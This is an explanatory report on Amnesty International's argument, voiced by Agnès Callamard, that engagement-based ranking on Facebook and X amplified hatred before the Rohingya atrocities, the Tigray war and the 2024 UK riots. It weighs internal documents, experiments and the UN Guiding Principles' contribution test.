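# Agnès Callamard and Amnesty International on social media recommendation algorithms and atrocity

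## Callamard, Amnesty and the case against engagement-based feeds

Agnès Callamard is a French human rights specialist and, since 2021, the Secretary General of Amnesty International, a membership organisation that investigates and campaigns against human rights abuses around the world. During her tenure, Amnesty has argued that the feeds of the largest social media platforms contribute to serious abuses. It holds that the companies failed to take down hateful posts and that their software also spread them, because it orders what each user sees by how strongly that user will probably respond, and strong responses bring in advertising money. Amnesty has made this argument about Facebook's role in the 2017 killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, and in the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and about TikTok's effect on young users.

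Callamard spent much of her earlier career on free expression. She took her first job at Amnesty in 1998, three years after a doctorate on displacement and conflict in Malawi, according to SXSW London's *Agnès Callamard*. She was chief of staff to Secretary General Pierre Sané and later founded the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership, a standards body for aid agencies. According to openDemocracy's *Agnès Callamard*, she then spent nine years running ARTICLE 19, which defends free speech and is named after the article on opinion and expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She next directed the Global Freedom of Expression project at Columbia University in New York. Between 2016 and 2021 she was also the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary killings, an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings and reports on them to the UN.

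Amnesty International (2021) announced Callamard's appointment as Secretary General in March of that year. She succeeded Julie Verhaar, the acting head. Her official biography, Amnesty International's *Dr. Agnès Callamard*, still listed her as Secretary General in August 2026. It describes her as head of the organisation's human rights work and its chief spokesperson. Her statements about platforms therefore represent Amnesty's position, and the evidence for them is in the reports that Amnesty's researchers write.

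### Surveillance Giants

Amnesty International's argument predates Callamard's tenure. *Surveillance Giants*, its report on how Google and Facebook make money, came out in 2019, sixteen months before her appointment, when Kumi Naidoo was Secretary General. The companies offer useful services and collect data on their users and on visitors to other websites where they have trackers. They use software to build detailed profiles from this data and predict people's interests and behaviour. They sell advertisers the chance to reach a chosen group, but not the data itself. Advertising made up 84 per cent of Google's revenue at the time and 98 per cent of Facebook's.

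A company with that kind of income has a reason to keep people looking at the screen, since every extra minute allows more adverts and yields more data. According to Amnesty's researchers, the platforms therefore recommend whatever will best engage each user, and people click more readily on sensational or incendiary material. As a result, the software can end up promoting abusive and hateful posts. It can also send a user down a "rabbit hole", a run of recommendations increasingly focused on one harmful theme.

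The second of those steps is an empirical claim, and the best support for it in *Surveillance Giants* comes from Facebook's founder. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that, wherever the company draws the line on permitted content, posts close to the line get more engagement on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He was reporting the company's own research, which reflected badly on it. The report's other support is weaker. Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor, wrote that outrage and fear are among the best ways to hold attention, but this is an informed opinion. Amnesty also cited a 2018 paper by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, who found that hate crimes against refugees rose disproportionately in areas of high Facebook use when anti-refugee feeling ran high online. Their finding concerns Facebook use as a whole, so it can't separate the effect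 of ranking from the effect of having a place to post.

Facebook disputed the account, telling Amnesty that its focus was "the quality of time spent on Facebook, not the amount", and that its algorithms favoured posts likely to start meaningful conversations, the stated aim of a 2018 change to its ranking. It also pointed to its efforts to slow the spread of hate speech. The reply partly answers the charge that Facebook simply tries to maximise the time people spend on it. But posts that start conversations also draw comments, and software can count comments far more easily than it can judge whether they are meaningful.

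In 2019 this was a secondary theme. It fills a few pages of *Surveillance Giants*, and the launch statement, Amnesty International's *Facebook and Google’s pervasive surveillance poses an unprecedented danger to human rights* (2019), focuses on privacy and on advertisers who prey on vulnerable people. Its first demand was for laws to stop companies from requiring people to "consent" to the use of their personal data for advertising in order to access a service.

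Amnesty's case against engagement-based feeds links two separable practices, seeking attention and profiling users. Any medium funded by advertising has an incentive to seek attention, whether or not it profiles its audience, and Amnesty conceded that sensationalism in the mass media is nothing new. Profiling lets a platform work out what will hold a particular user's attention and charge advertisers more for the result. A law against targeted advertising would remove some of the profit from profiling but leave the older incentive to seek attention in place.

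### How engagement-based ranking works

Recommendation algorithms, which Amnesty calls "content-shaping algorithms", choose and order what each user sees. Engagement-based ranking does this by predicting how the user will respond to each item. The details differ between platforms and change often.

When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts from friends, groups and pages, and often from strangers. For each post, it uses the past behaviour of that person and similar people to estimate the probability of each response it can measure, such as a like, a comment, a share or a certain viewing time. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has given that kind of response, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. It then records what the user does and uses that record to improve its next predictions.

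In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 5. The two candidate posts are a calm one about a local event and one that accuses a member of a minority of a crime.

| Post | Probability of a like (weight 1) | Probability of a comment (weight 10) | Probability of a share (weight 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
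| Accusation | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.85 |

The accusation ranks first by a wide margin, although this user is only half as likely to like it. Most of its score comes from comments, and the formula counts angry and friendly comments equally. Even a comment saying the accusation is false pushes it up the feed. The higher position then brings more readers, some of whom also comment.

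The accusation can outrank the calm post without anyone at the company favouring it, and the formula contains no term for hostility. The weights still matter a good deal. If all three are set to 1, the accusation leads by only 0.15 to 0.12, and if only likes count, the calm post wins. Because the company picks the weights, Amnesty treats the outcome as the company's own conduct and not merely as a reflection of what users enjoy. However, the accusation still leads under equal weights because people in this example respond to it more. A platform can strengthen or weaken that response, but it did not create all of it.

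### Amplification and content moderation

Content moderation means detecting, demoting or removing posts that break a platform's rules. If moderators miss the accusation, it stays up, and the author's followers may see it. Amplification goes further than leaving the post up, because the ranking system puts it at the top of feeds where it would otherwise have sunk, or recommends it to people who never followed the author. A company could have slow, understaffed moderation and amplify nothing, or have good moderation and still amplify many posts that only just comply with the rules.

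Amnesty International's 2022 report on Myanmar, *The Social Atrocity*, relies heavily on this difference. It draws on the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. According to a document from July 2019, the company acted against only about 2 per cent of the hate speech on the platform. That August, an employee wrote that the core mechanics of the product, including its optimisation for engagement, were "a significant part of why these types of speech flourish". In a December memo, another employee conceded that Facebook would never remove everything harmful but could at least "stop magnifying harmful content by giving it unnatural distribution".

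These are the views of people with inside access who were writing for colleagues, so they deserve more weight than an outsider's guess, but they include no figure for the size of the effect. Measuring amplification requires comparing a post's actual reach with its reach under another way of ordering the feed, and there is no obvious choice. The comparison could be with a chronological feed, which rewards whoever posts most often, or with the same ranking using different weights. Outside researchers mostly lack the data to make either comparison.

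An organisation that defends free expression can more easily object to how platforms rank posts than to how they moderate them, because changing the ranking doesn't remove any posts. As Amnesty International pointed out in 2019, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Much other speech that shocks or offends is legally protected, and a demand to delete more posts would soon conflict with that protection.

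The advantage is only partial. Every ordering gives some speakers less reach than another ordering would, and *Surveillance Giants* reported complaints from LGBTI video makers that YouTube's algorithm suppressed their work, which YouTube denied. Platforms also enforce their rules by demoting posts in the ranking, so ranking and content moderation overlap.

### When a company contributes to harm

Amnesty relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to argue that a company's ranking formula can leave it with obligations to victims. The principles are a non-binding standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor who served as the UN's special representative on the subject, wrote them. They call for every company to carry out human rights due diligence, which means continuing work to find, prevent and account for its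 effects on people's rights. They also distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm, and Ruggie (2016) stressed in a letter that each brings a different responsibility.

| Relation to the harm | What the company should do | Does it owe remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm through its own activities | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| It contributes to harm that another party does | Stop or prevent its contribution, and use its leverage over the other party to reduce what remains | Yes |
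| It does neither, but a business relationship directly links its operations, products or services to the harm | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship | No, though it may help |

Remedy here means repairing the harm through compensation, restoration, apology or changes that prevent a repeat. "Leverage" is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever does the harm. Nobody accuses Meta of carrying out the killings in Myanmar, so what it owes depends on whether it belongs in the second row, where Amnesty put it, or the third.

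Ruggie explained how to find that border in a dispute about banks. A group of large banks had argued that they could contribute to harm only through activities of their own, such as their employment practices, and never through what their clients did. Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, rejected this and described a continuum between contribution and linkage. Where a case falls on it depends on:

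- how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm;
- how far it knew, or should have known, about the harm;
- how good its efforts to reduce the harm were.

One of his examples was a general loan to a private prison company with a record of alleged abuse. A bank that makes such a loan without close scrutiny and strict conditions is "squarely in 'contribution' territory", even if the money isn't for a particular prison. In a letter on the same dispute, Ruggie (2017) added that one should weigh the factors together, and that a company's position can change over time.

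The next year, Ruggie (2018) took up the case of social media in *Facebook in the Rest of the World*. He allowed that a company might unwittingly get even a grave case wrong once or twice, but argued that persistent refusal to make substantial changes made the finding of contribution "inescapable". He wanted Facebook to change, "beginning with its business model". But his reasoning rests on the company's slow response to repeated warnings, and he did not discuss ranking. Basing contribution on a failure to act fits the Guiding Principles, which count omissions as well as actions among a company's activities. Amnesty could therefore, in principle, have argued for contribution from failed moderation alone. Amplification strengthens the case on Ruggie's first factor, because a company that pushes a post towards the people most likely to respond has done more than leave it up.

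The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, uses the same three relations in its guidelines for multinational companies. It adds that contribution must be substantial, which excludes "minor or trivial contributions". Amnesty International used the OECD's 2018 guidance, under which a company's activity should substantially increase the risk of harm, not just create the general conditions that make it possible. Running a popular network in a country with ethnic tensions would not by itself meet that standard. Under the 2023 edition of the guidelines, individual consumers are not generally "business relationships", but a company can contribute to harm they cause. Direct linkage therefore largely does not apply to hatred that private users post, and the question is whether the platform contributed to the harm.

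The Guiding Principles treat the responsibility to respect human rights as distinct from legal liability, which national law mostly defines, so a company can fail to meet that responsibility without being guilty of a crime. According to their commentary, the usual international standard for aiding and abetting a crime is *knowingly* providing practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime. Under Ruggie's second factor, it can be enough that a company should have known. No court enforces the Guiding Principles as such, and in the case of Myanmar, Amnesty both gathered the evidence and applied the standard.

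A finding of contribution also does not require proof that the harm would not have happened without the company. The OECD condition compares risks as they stood before the harm. If a company's ranking made an attack on a minority substantially more likely, the company could still have contributed even if historians later found orders showing that the army would have attacked anyway. For the same reason, a finding of contribution is not an estimate of how many people a different feed would have saved.

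## Facebook and the 2017 atrocities against the Rohingya

On 25 August 2017, a Rohingya armed group attacked security posts in northern Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded by attacking the area's entire Rohingya population. Over the following months, as Amnesty International documented, the security forces killed thousands of people, committed sexual violence against hundreds of women and girls and burned down hundreds of villages, often with the help of local vigilantes. More than 702,000 people fled to Bangladesh, over 80 per cent of the Rohingya who had lived in northern Rakhine. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that genocidal intent could be inferred from the evidence, and in 2022 the United States government declared the atrocities a genocide.

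Most internet users in Myanmar had only recently come online. Military governments had censored every kind of publication until 2011, when about 0.23 per cent of the population used the internet. By 2017 the figure was 26 per cent, and Facebook dominated internet use. It had about 10 million users in the country in 2016 and perhaps 20 million two years later. Phones usually came with the app already installed, shopkeepers set up profiles for their customers, and from 2016 people could use a basic version without paying for data. The government posted official announcements on Facebook, which helped make it look like a reliable source of news.

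Hatred of the Rohingya was common on Facebook. The UN mission found more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against them or against Muslims in general. Some of the most prominent belonged to Ma Ba Tha, a radical Buddhist nationalist organisation, and to Wirathu, a monk affiliated with it. Hundreds of military personnel also ran fake accounts, news pages and celebrity pages and filled them with inflammatory posts, according to a 2018 *New York Times* investigation. A week into the attacks, the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on his own page that Myanmar "has no Rohingya race".

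### How Amnesty investigated

Amnesty International published *The Social Atrocity* on 29 September 2022. In an accompanying statement, Callamard said that before the atrocities "Facebook's algorithms were intensifying a storm of hatred against the Rohingya" and that this contributed to real-world violence. Her claim concerns ranking as well as slow moderation, and it needs different evidence than a claim about slow moderation alone.

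Amnesty's researchers worked on the report from February to June 2022. They interviewed ten Rohingya activists and refugees remotely, most of them in the camps of Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, and twelve experts, including former staff of Meta (Facebook's parent company), Myanmar activists, academics and lawyers. They also studied the Facebook Papers, including unpublished files obtained from journalists. In May they asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred of the Rohingya. Meta replied that it could not discuss that period because of ongoing litigation. In June it declined to respond to the report's allegations.

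The interviews are good evidence of what people saw on Facebook, what they reported and whom they warned. But users can't tell why a post appeared in their feeds. Amnesty International relied mainly on the Facebook Papers for evidence of that, and it acknowledged that most of them date from after 2017.

### Ranking, recommendations and payments

The general case for amplification rests on comments and shares. According to the December 2019 memo in the Facebook Papers, research had shown that outrage and misinformation were more likely to go viral. When Facebook ran experiments that left predicted shares out of the ranking, its measures of misinformation and hate improved. These experiments are the closest thing to a test of amplification in Amnesty International's report, because they compared the feed with and without one part of the formula. However, Amnesty gives no figure for the improvement,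 and nothing indicates that the experiments covered Myanmar. The memo's author also wrote that "we don't know" what virality does in places where people are already disposed to believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups.

One account from Myanmar suggests that Facebook's algorithms could spread hateful posts further even when users objected to them. After deadly riots in the city of Mandalay in July 2014, Facebook supported a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", by releasing stickers that users could put on hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share". Matt Schissler, an academic then based in Yangon, said that the algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, so the stickers made hateful posts more popular. The evidence is an activist's account, reported in a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, and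 Amnesty International wrote only that the stickers "may" have had this effect. Still, the account concerns Myanmar before the atrocities, which is rare among the evidence on ranking.

On group recommendations, Amnesty cited a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, which *The Wall Street Journal* made public in 2020. Facebook's researchers had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups and concluded that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came through the company's recommendation tools. Some of those people might have found the groups anyway. The figure would also be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for other groups, such as gardening groups. If most people joined those through recommendations too, the tools were promoting groups in general, although Facebook would still have been introducing people to extremists.

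Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked in Myanmar, was most worried by local Facebook groups and pages that carried rumours of imminent Muslim attacks and named nearby landmarks. But she told Amnesty International that these became popular because people searched for their own town, which doesn't require a recommendation. Before the anniversary of the 11 September attacks in 2017, chain messages warned Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was planning violence, and mobs then attacked Muslim homes and a mosque in two towns. Rio suspected that the senders had picked recipients from religious groups on Facebook. If so, Facebook helped the senders find recipients, but this doesn't show that its ranking spread the messages.

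The evidence on autoplayed video is more direct, but it dates from after the atrocities. In 2020 a team at Meta investigated a video by Wirathu, whom the company had banned two years earlier. According to an internal document, over 70 per cent of the video's views came from "chaining", in which the software chooses the next video and plays it automatically. Chaining also accounted for 53 per cent of all video time in Myanmar. Views and viewing time are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but this video probably depended on autoplay more than most did. The document shows that Facebook's software was delivering Wirathu's video to people who hadn't chosen it, but not how his videos spread in 2017.

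Instant Articles involved direct payments. Under this programme, publishers put articles on Facebook itself and received a share of the advertising money, which depended on clicks and views. Facebook brought it to Myanmar in 2016. Rio counted the websites that got the most engagement on Facebook there:

| Year | Legitimate media among the ten most engaging websites |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2017 | 2 |
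| 2018 | 0 |

Clickbait and fake news sites took their place. Some of the owners only wanted to make money. According to Rio's figures, which *MIT Technology Review* published in 2021, a successful operator could earn thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary. Rio told Amnesty International that many of these sites claimed that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques or that the Rohingya were having abnormal numbers of children.

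This evidence comes from Myanmar, covers the months before the attacks, and concerns something Facebook actively did. But the counts don't show how much of the sites' output attacked the Rohingya, and Facebook's audience grew so quickly in those years that a change in readers could explain part of the shift. Even so, paying publishers by the click gave people with no interest in the army's campaign a reason to repeat its propaganda.

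### The warnings and the moderators

People who knew Myanmar began warning Facebook five years before the atrocities. In November 2012 Htaike Htaike Aung, of a local technology NGO, raised hate speech with the company's director of global public policy at a conference in Azerbaijan. She repeated her concerns in 2013, and she and other activists went to the company's headquarters in California in 2014. In March 2015 Schissler gave a presentation there. An employee asked him over lunch whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it could. Two months later David Madden, founder of a technology hub in Yangon, told staff that Facebook risked becoming in Myanmar what radio had been in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. He repeated the warning in January 2017.

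Two people died in four days of riots in Mandalay after Wirathu shared a false rumour that two Muslim tea shop owners had raped a Buddhist employee. Activists had tried to alert Facebook in a private group before the riots but got no answer. The authorities then blocked the site, and when Schissler wrote to a contact at the company about the block, he got an immediate reply.

Most of these warnings were about hate speech and Facebook's failure to deal with it. Madden told Amnesty International that activists did not use the language of algorithms but had pointed out how fast dangerous posts went viral. Meta therefore can't plausibly claim it didn't know what people were posting in Myanmar. It is harder to establish whether Meta understood that its own ranking made this worse.

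In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. The number in 2017 is unknown. Frenkel and Kang put it at five in April 2018, for 18 million users, while Meta told US legislators in June 2018 that it had added "dozens" over two years. Company staff told Rio in June 2017 that moderators reviewed reports within six hours on average. She and her colleagues then tested this by reporting posts, and most of their reports got no answer within 48 hours. The UN mission later made four reports about a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" and drew comments demanding his death. Each time, Facebook answered that the post broke none of its rules.

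In October 2020 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook proactively identified about 94 per cent of the hate speech it took down. The internal document from July 2019 says the company acted on only about 2 per cent of the hate speech on the platform. Amnesty International pointed out that these figures are compatible because they are percentages of different things. Suppose that users publish 1,000 hateful posts. Facebook acts on about 20 of them, and the other 980 stay up. Its own systems find about 19 of the 20, and it learns of the other one some other way, such as from a user's report. The 94 per cent is the share of removed posts that Facebook found itself, so it would stay the same if the number of hateful posts it missed doubled. The 2 per cent is closer to what the Rohingya needed to know, but it is one employee's summary of the best estimates he or she had seen, and it covers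 Facebook as a whole.

### Did Meta contribute?

Amnesty International applied the contribution test to two harms: the discrimination in the hateful posts themselves and the violence they helped to bring about. In Amnesty's view, the ranking and recommendation systems enabled both harms, and Instant Articles gave others a motive to contribute to them. Meta knew or should have known of the risk from the activists' warnings and its own research, but made only negligible efforts to reduce it. Amnesty concluded that Meta's contribution was substantial.

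The case that Facebook contributed to discrimination against the Rohingya is strong even without considering its algorithms. Facebook ran Myanmar's dominant medium, received specific warnings for years and employed almost nobody who could read the posts. Ruggie treated this kind of persistent failure as grounds for finding contribution. Callamard's claim that the algorithms contributed to the violence also requires that ranking gave hateful posts much more reach than they would otherwise have had, and that this extra reach made attacks much more likely.

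Nobody has published a measurement of the first link for Myanmar before the atrocities. Large engagement counts aren't enough to establish it. A post by a well-known meteorologist about a "common enemy" collected 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares, but he had more than 1.5 million followers, so a chronological feed would also have shown it to many people. The internal research that Amnesty cites as proof of Meta's knowledge is mixed, and only the 2016 German study concerned extremism. A 2012 experiment on 689,003 users found that changing the emotional content of feeds affected users' moods, and a 2015 study found that the algorithm slightly reduced the variety of political views people saw.

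The UN mission called the role of social media "significant", but its finding is about what people posted and how others responded, not about what the algorithms did. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, told Amnesty that it had no information about how the algorithms worked. BSR, a consultancy that Facebook commissioned to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, wrote in 2018 that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". Critics have since faulted that assessment for leaving out the algorithms.

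The second link is one of several possible explanations for the atrocities. The state had persecuted the Rohingya for decades. Mobs killed Muslims in Rakhine in 2012, when so few people were online that the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, thought online rhetoric was unlikely to have been decisive. In November 2016, state media printed an article that called the Rohingya "human fleas". Soldiers under a chain of command carried out much of the killing, and Amnesty had traced responsibility to the top of the army in an earlier investigation.

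Amnesty's best reply is that these causes worked together. According to Rio, the army and Ma Ba Tha used clickbait headlines, requests for likes and mass tagging to push their posts up the feed, so Facebook's ranking helped spread state propaganda. Rio accepted that the events of 2017 are difficult to tie to individual posts, but argued that years of campaigning on Facebook had helped create overwhelming public support for the army's use of force. The contribution test requires only that the company substantially raised the risk, and Meta has data that could show whether it did.

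This answers the objection that the army would have attacked anyway, but it deals less well with the missing measurement. Meta's silence is a good reason to demand the data, but it is weak evidence of what the data would show. The claim that Meta contributed through neglect is well supported by the published evidence. Its ranking system probably contributed too, given how it worked everywhere else, but the size of that contribution is unknown.

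Meta has admitted only to neglect, saying in November 2018 that before that year "we weren't doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to incite violence. According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), the company had for years described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that failed to moderate hateful material adequately. Its admission of poor moderation fits that description, which an admission about ranking would contradict.

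### Research on ranking, hostility and violence

Independent research supports the view that hostile posts do well under engagement-based ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite studies in which posts that were sensationalist, moralising, toxic or hostile to an opposing group drew more engagement. A field experiment has shown that the relationship is causal for toxic posts. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rankings that both rewarded engagement and adapted to the user made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more ideologically extreme material.

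The evidence is less clear on whether this changes how people feel about each other. In experiments published in 2023, researchers working with Meta altered the feeds of American users. Some participants got a chronological feed, some saw far fewer reshared posts and others saw less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes affected political polarisation. The result on reshares is awkward for Amnesty because sharing is central to its account of virality. But the researchers measured attitudes with surveys, and a feed can carry more hatred without changing the average answer. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, points out that changing a feed also alters how people interact with one another. An experiment that changes only a few people's feeds cannot fully test this, because everyone else is still posting for the old algorithm.

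Later experiments did find small effects. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days. When they moved posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes lower, hostility towards the other party fell by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up the feed, and others added news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. American polarisation has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the change reversed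 roughly two and a half years of growth. The alternative rankings had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence.

That last result is the closest to Amnesty's claim, and it counts against the idea that ranking readily makes people favour violence. But it is weak evidence about Myanmar. The participants were Americans with many other sources of news, and most of them probably had no inclination to attack anyone. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed. Nor does an atrocity require a shift in average opinion, since it may be enough for a small number of people to become willing to kill and for many others to do nothing to stop them.

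There is better evidence that hateful media can increase killing, but it concerns radio rather than ranking algorithms. In a 2012 study that Amnesty International cites, David Yanagizawa compared Rwandan villages that could receive the extremist station RTLM during the genocide with villages that could not. Killings were 65 to 77 per cent higher where people could hear it. This supports Madden's warning about what a dominant medium full of incitement can do. But RTLM broadcast the same programmes to every listener, so the study does not measure what a personalised feed would add.

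### X and the 2024 riots in the UK

Amnesty was later able to examine the ranking code itself in another case. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, in the north of England. Within hours, people were claiming online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. He was born in Britain. Rioters attacked a mosque in Southport and tried to burn down buildings housing asylum seekers in other towns. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, concluded that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the violence.

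X published source code for its recommendation algorithm in March 2023. Amnesty International (2025) analysed it and found that the design favoured contentious engagement over safety. The algorithm's main component is the "heavy ranker", which Amnesty International describes as the machine-learning system that determines which posts get promoted. Under this system, a falsehood can rise faster than verified information, however harmful the falsehood is. *Technical Explainer on X's Recommender System and the 2024 Racist Riots* (2025) concludes that X played a "central role" in spreading the false stories that fuelled the riots.

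Amnesty had to infer how Facebook's ranking worked in Myanmar from employees' memos, so X's published code is an improvement. But the code can't show how much the ranking increased any particular post's reach. It was sixteen months old when the riots began, and X may have changed it by then. The false claims also spread on every other large platform, and according to Ofcom, some of the accounts posting them had more than 100,000 followers.

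X had also weakened its moderation after Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. It dismissed safety staff and restored accounts it had banned for hate, including that of the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Researchers at three Californian universities found that the weekly rate of hate speech on X was about 50 per cent higher between the purchase and May 2023 than in the months before the purchase, though they could not attribute the rise to a particular policy. Amnesty International wrote to X in July 2025 about the lack of evidence that it had carried out human rights due diligence on these changes, and X did not respond.

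## Facebook in Ethiopia's Tigray war and the claims for reparations

Three years after the attacks on the Rohingya, war broke out in northern Ethiopia. On 4 November 2020 Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed accused forces loyal to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party governing the Tigray region, of attacking army bases, and sent in federal troops. The fighting lasted two years and spread to the neighbouring Amhara and Afar regions. By one estimate, up to 600,000 civilians died. Amnesty found that every party committed war crimes. It also found, with Human Rights Watch, that officials and security forces from Amhara had carried out ethnic cleansing of Tigrayans in Western Tigray.

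Fewer than one in ten Ethiopians use Facebook, but it is the country's most popular social network, and journalists get news from it. Abiy used it to call Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in July 2021. Insults such as "junta" and "daytime hyenas", which he had first aimed at the TPLF, became common names for any Tigrayan. The government cut off the internet in Tigray the day after the war began, so most people there could not see or report what others were writing about them.

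### What Amnesty found

Amnesty International published *A Death Sentence for My Father* in October 2023, a year after the truce. In an accompanying statement, Callamard said "three years after its staggering failures in Myanmar", Meta had again contributed to serious human rights abuses through its algorithms and its "data-hungry business model". She said the company had ignored repeated warnings and had not taken appropriate measures even after the war started.

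Amnesty's researchers worked from February to July 2023. They interviewed six people harmed by Facebook posts and nine others, including journalists, digital rights experts and content moderators, and read the Facebook Papers that were already public. Amnesty disclosed that two of the six people harmed were suing Meta in Kenya, that one of those two was an Amnesty employee acting in a personal capacity, and that Amnesty itself had joined the case as an interested party. It assessed Meta's conduct as a whole and did not judge whether particular posts met the legal definition of advocacy of hatred.

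Meta replied that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the findings and that Ethiopia was a priority country, but said it couldn't respond more fully because of the litigation. In an earlier letter, it said its improvements since 2020 included being able to review posts in Ethiopia's four most widely spoken languages, hiring more Ethiopians and simplifying its reporting tools.

The findings on moderation resemble those from Myanmar. Sama, the contractor in Nairobi that moderated Ethiopian posts, employed about 25 people for a country of 117 million. They covered three of Ethiopia's 85 languages. In 2020 Facebook had no software to detect hate speech in Amharic, the federal government's working language. In 2021 Facebook's staff rated the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and the company's capacity to respond as zero out of three.

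Activists in Myanmar had mostly complained about hateful posts, but in 2019 Ethiopian activists told Meta's East Africa team directly that the algorithm was showing them hateful material they did not want. According to Befekadu Hailu, whose organisation arranged the meeting, an official answered that users determine what the algorithm shows them. In July 2020 a group of civil society organisations wrote to ask Meta to stop its algorithms from amplifying content that incited violence in Ethiopia. Meta replied in October, weeks before the war, that it had already deployed "multiple interventions" to slow the spread of inflammatory content there. Meta therefore knew by 2020 that its algorithms were accused of amplifying such content, whatever it had understood about ranking in Myanmar in 2017.

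A UN commission on Ethiopia concluded in 2023 that hate speech, particularly online, had stoked tensions and made people targets of incitement. It also found signs that Facebook had been slow and understaffed, but it called for further independent investigation into how far online hatred had contributed to the violence. Amnesty International presented its report as that investigation. The report's most detailed evidence concerns the killing of one man.

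### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with more than 50,000 followers, posted his photograph and claimed that he was "hiding" at the university after committing abuses. The next day it posted his photograph again, named his neighbourhood, and accused him of stealing large sums, helping with a massacre and assisting TPLF military operations. His family denies the allegations. Some commenters called him a snake, and others asked why people were wasting time writing on Facebook when they could go and get him at home.

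A friend alerted his son, Abrham Meareg, who reported the posts repeatedly from 14 October under different complaint categories but got no answer. Members of Meta's "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected local organisations a special channel for urgent reports, also flagged the posts and raised them in two video meetings that month. Meta agreed only to monitor them. One partner recalled Meta staff saying they were not "arbiters of the truth".

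On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him outside his house. He lay dying in the street for seven hours while the men threatened anyone who tried to help. On 11 November, eight days after the killing and four weeks after Abrham Meareg first reported the posts, Facebook told him that they broke its rules and that it had removed them. But he says one of them was still circulating in December 2022.

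This was a clear failure of moderation. The posts named a man, said where he lived and accused him of mass murder during an ethnic war, and Facebook eventually decided that they broke its rules. A shortage of moderators explains only part of the delay, because the trusted partners reached Meta's staff and the staff chose to leave the posts up. More senior judgement also made things worse in another case. In July 2021 Facebook's Amharic detection software flagged a post accusing Tigrayan civilians of helping the TPLF commit atrocities, and two Amharic-speaking moderators agreed that it should come down, but Meta then restored it. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review such decisions, later ruled that the post violated the rules on incitement.

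The case provides much less evidence about amplification. The page had 50,000 followers, so the posts could have reached many people in Bahir Dar through a purely chronological feed. Nobody outside Meta knows how many people saw the posts or how many of those people saw them through a recommendation. Neighbours told Abrham Meareg that the killers kept referring to the Facebook posts. If so, the posts probably played some part in the choice of victim, but the killers could have found them by following the page or hearing about it from a friend. Goldberg (2026) reported in *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* that other users rushed to deny the accusations. Under engagement-based ranking, those denials may have helped the posts spread.

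Amnesty's other cases are good evidence that Facebook left dangerous posts online but, again, they don't show how far its ranking spread them. Posts in December 2020 made accusations against Freweyni Itsay's father, a Tigrayan businessman, and militiamen who repeated the accusations killed him about two years later. Some of the posts were still up in May 2023. One account's call for the arrest of the journalist Lucy Kassa, who had already fled to Nairobi, drew more than 6,000 likes, but the account had over 200,000 followers.

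### Meaningful Social Interactions

The Ethiopian report gives more detail on the formula behind Facebook's amplification of posts. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around a measure called Meaningful Social Interactions, or MSI. Zuckerberg presented the change as part of an effort to "fix" the platform and improve users' well-being, with more posts from friends and fewer from publishers. Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen. An internal memo from 2019 defined a meaningful social interaction as an action by one user followed by a response from another, so an exchange of threats would count.

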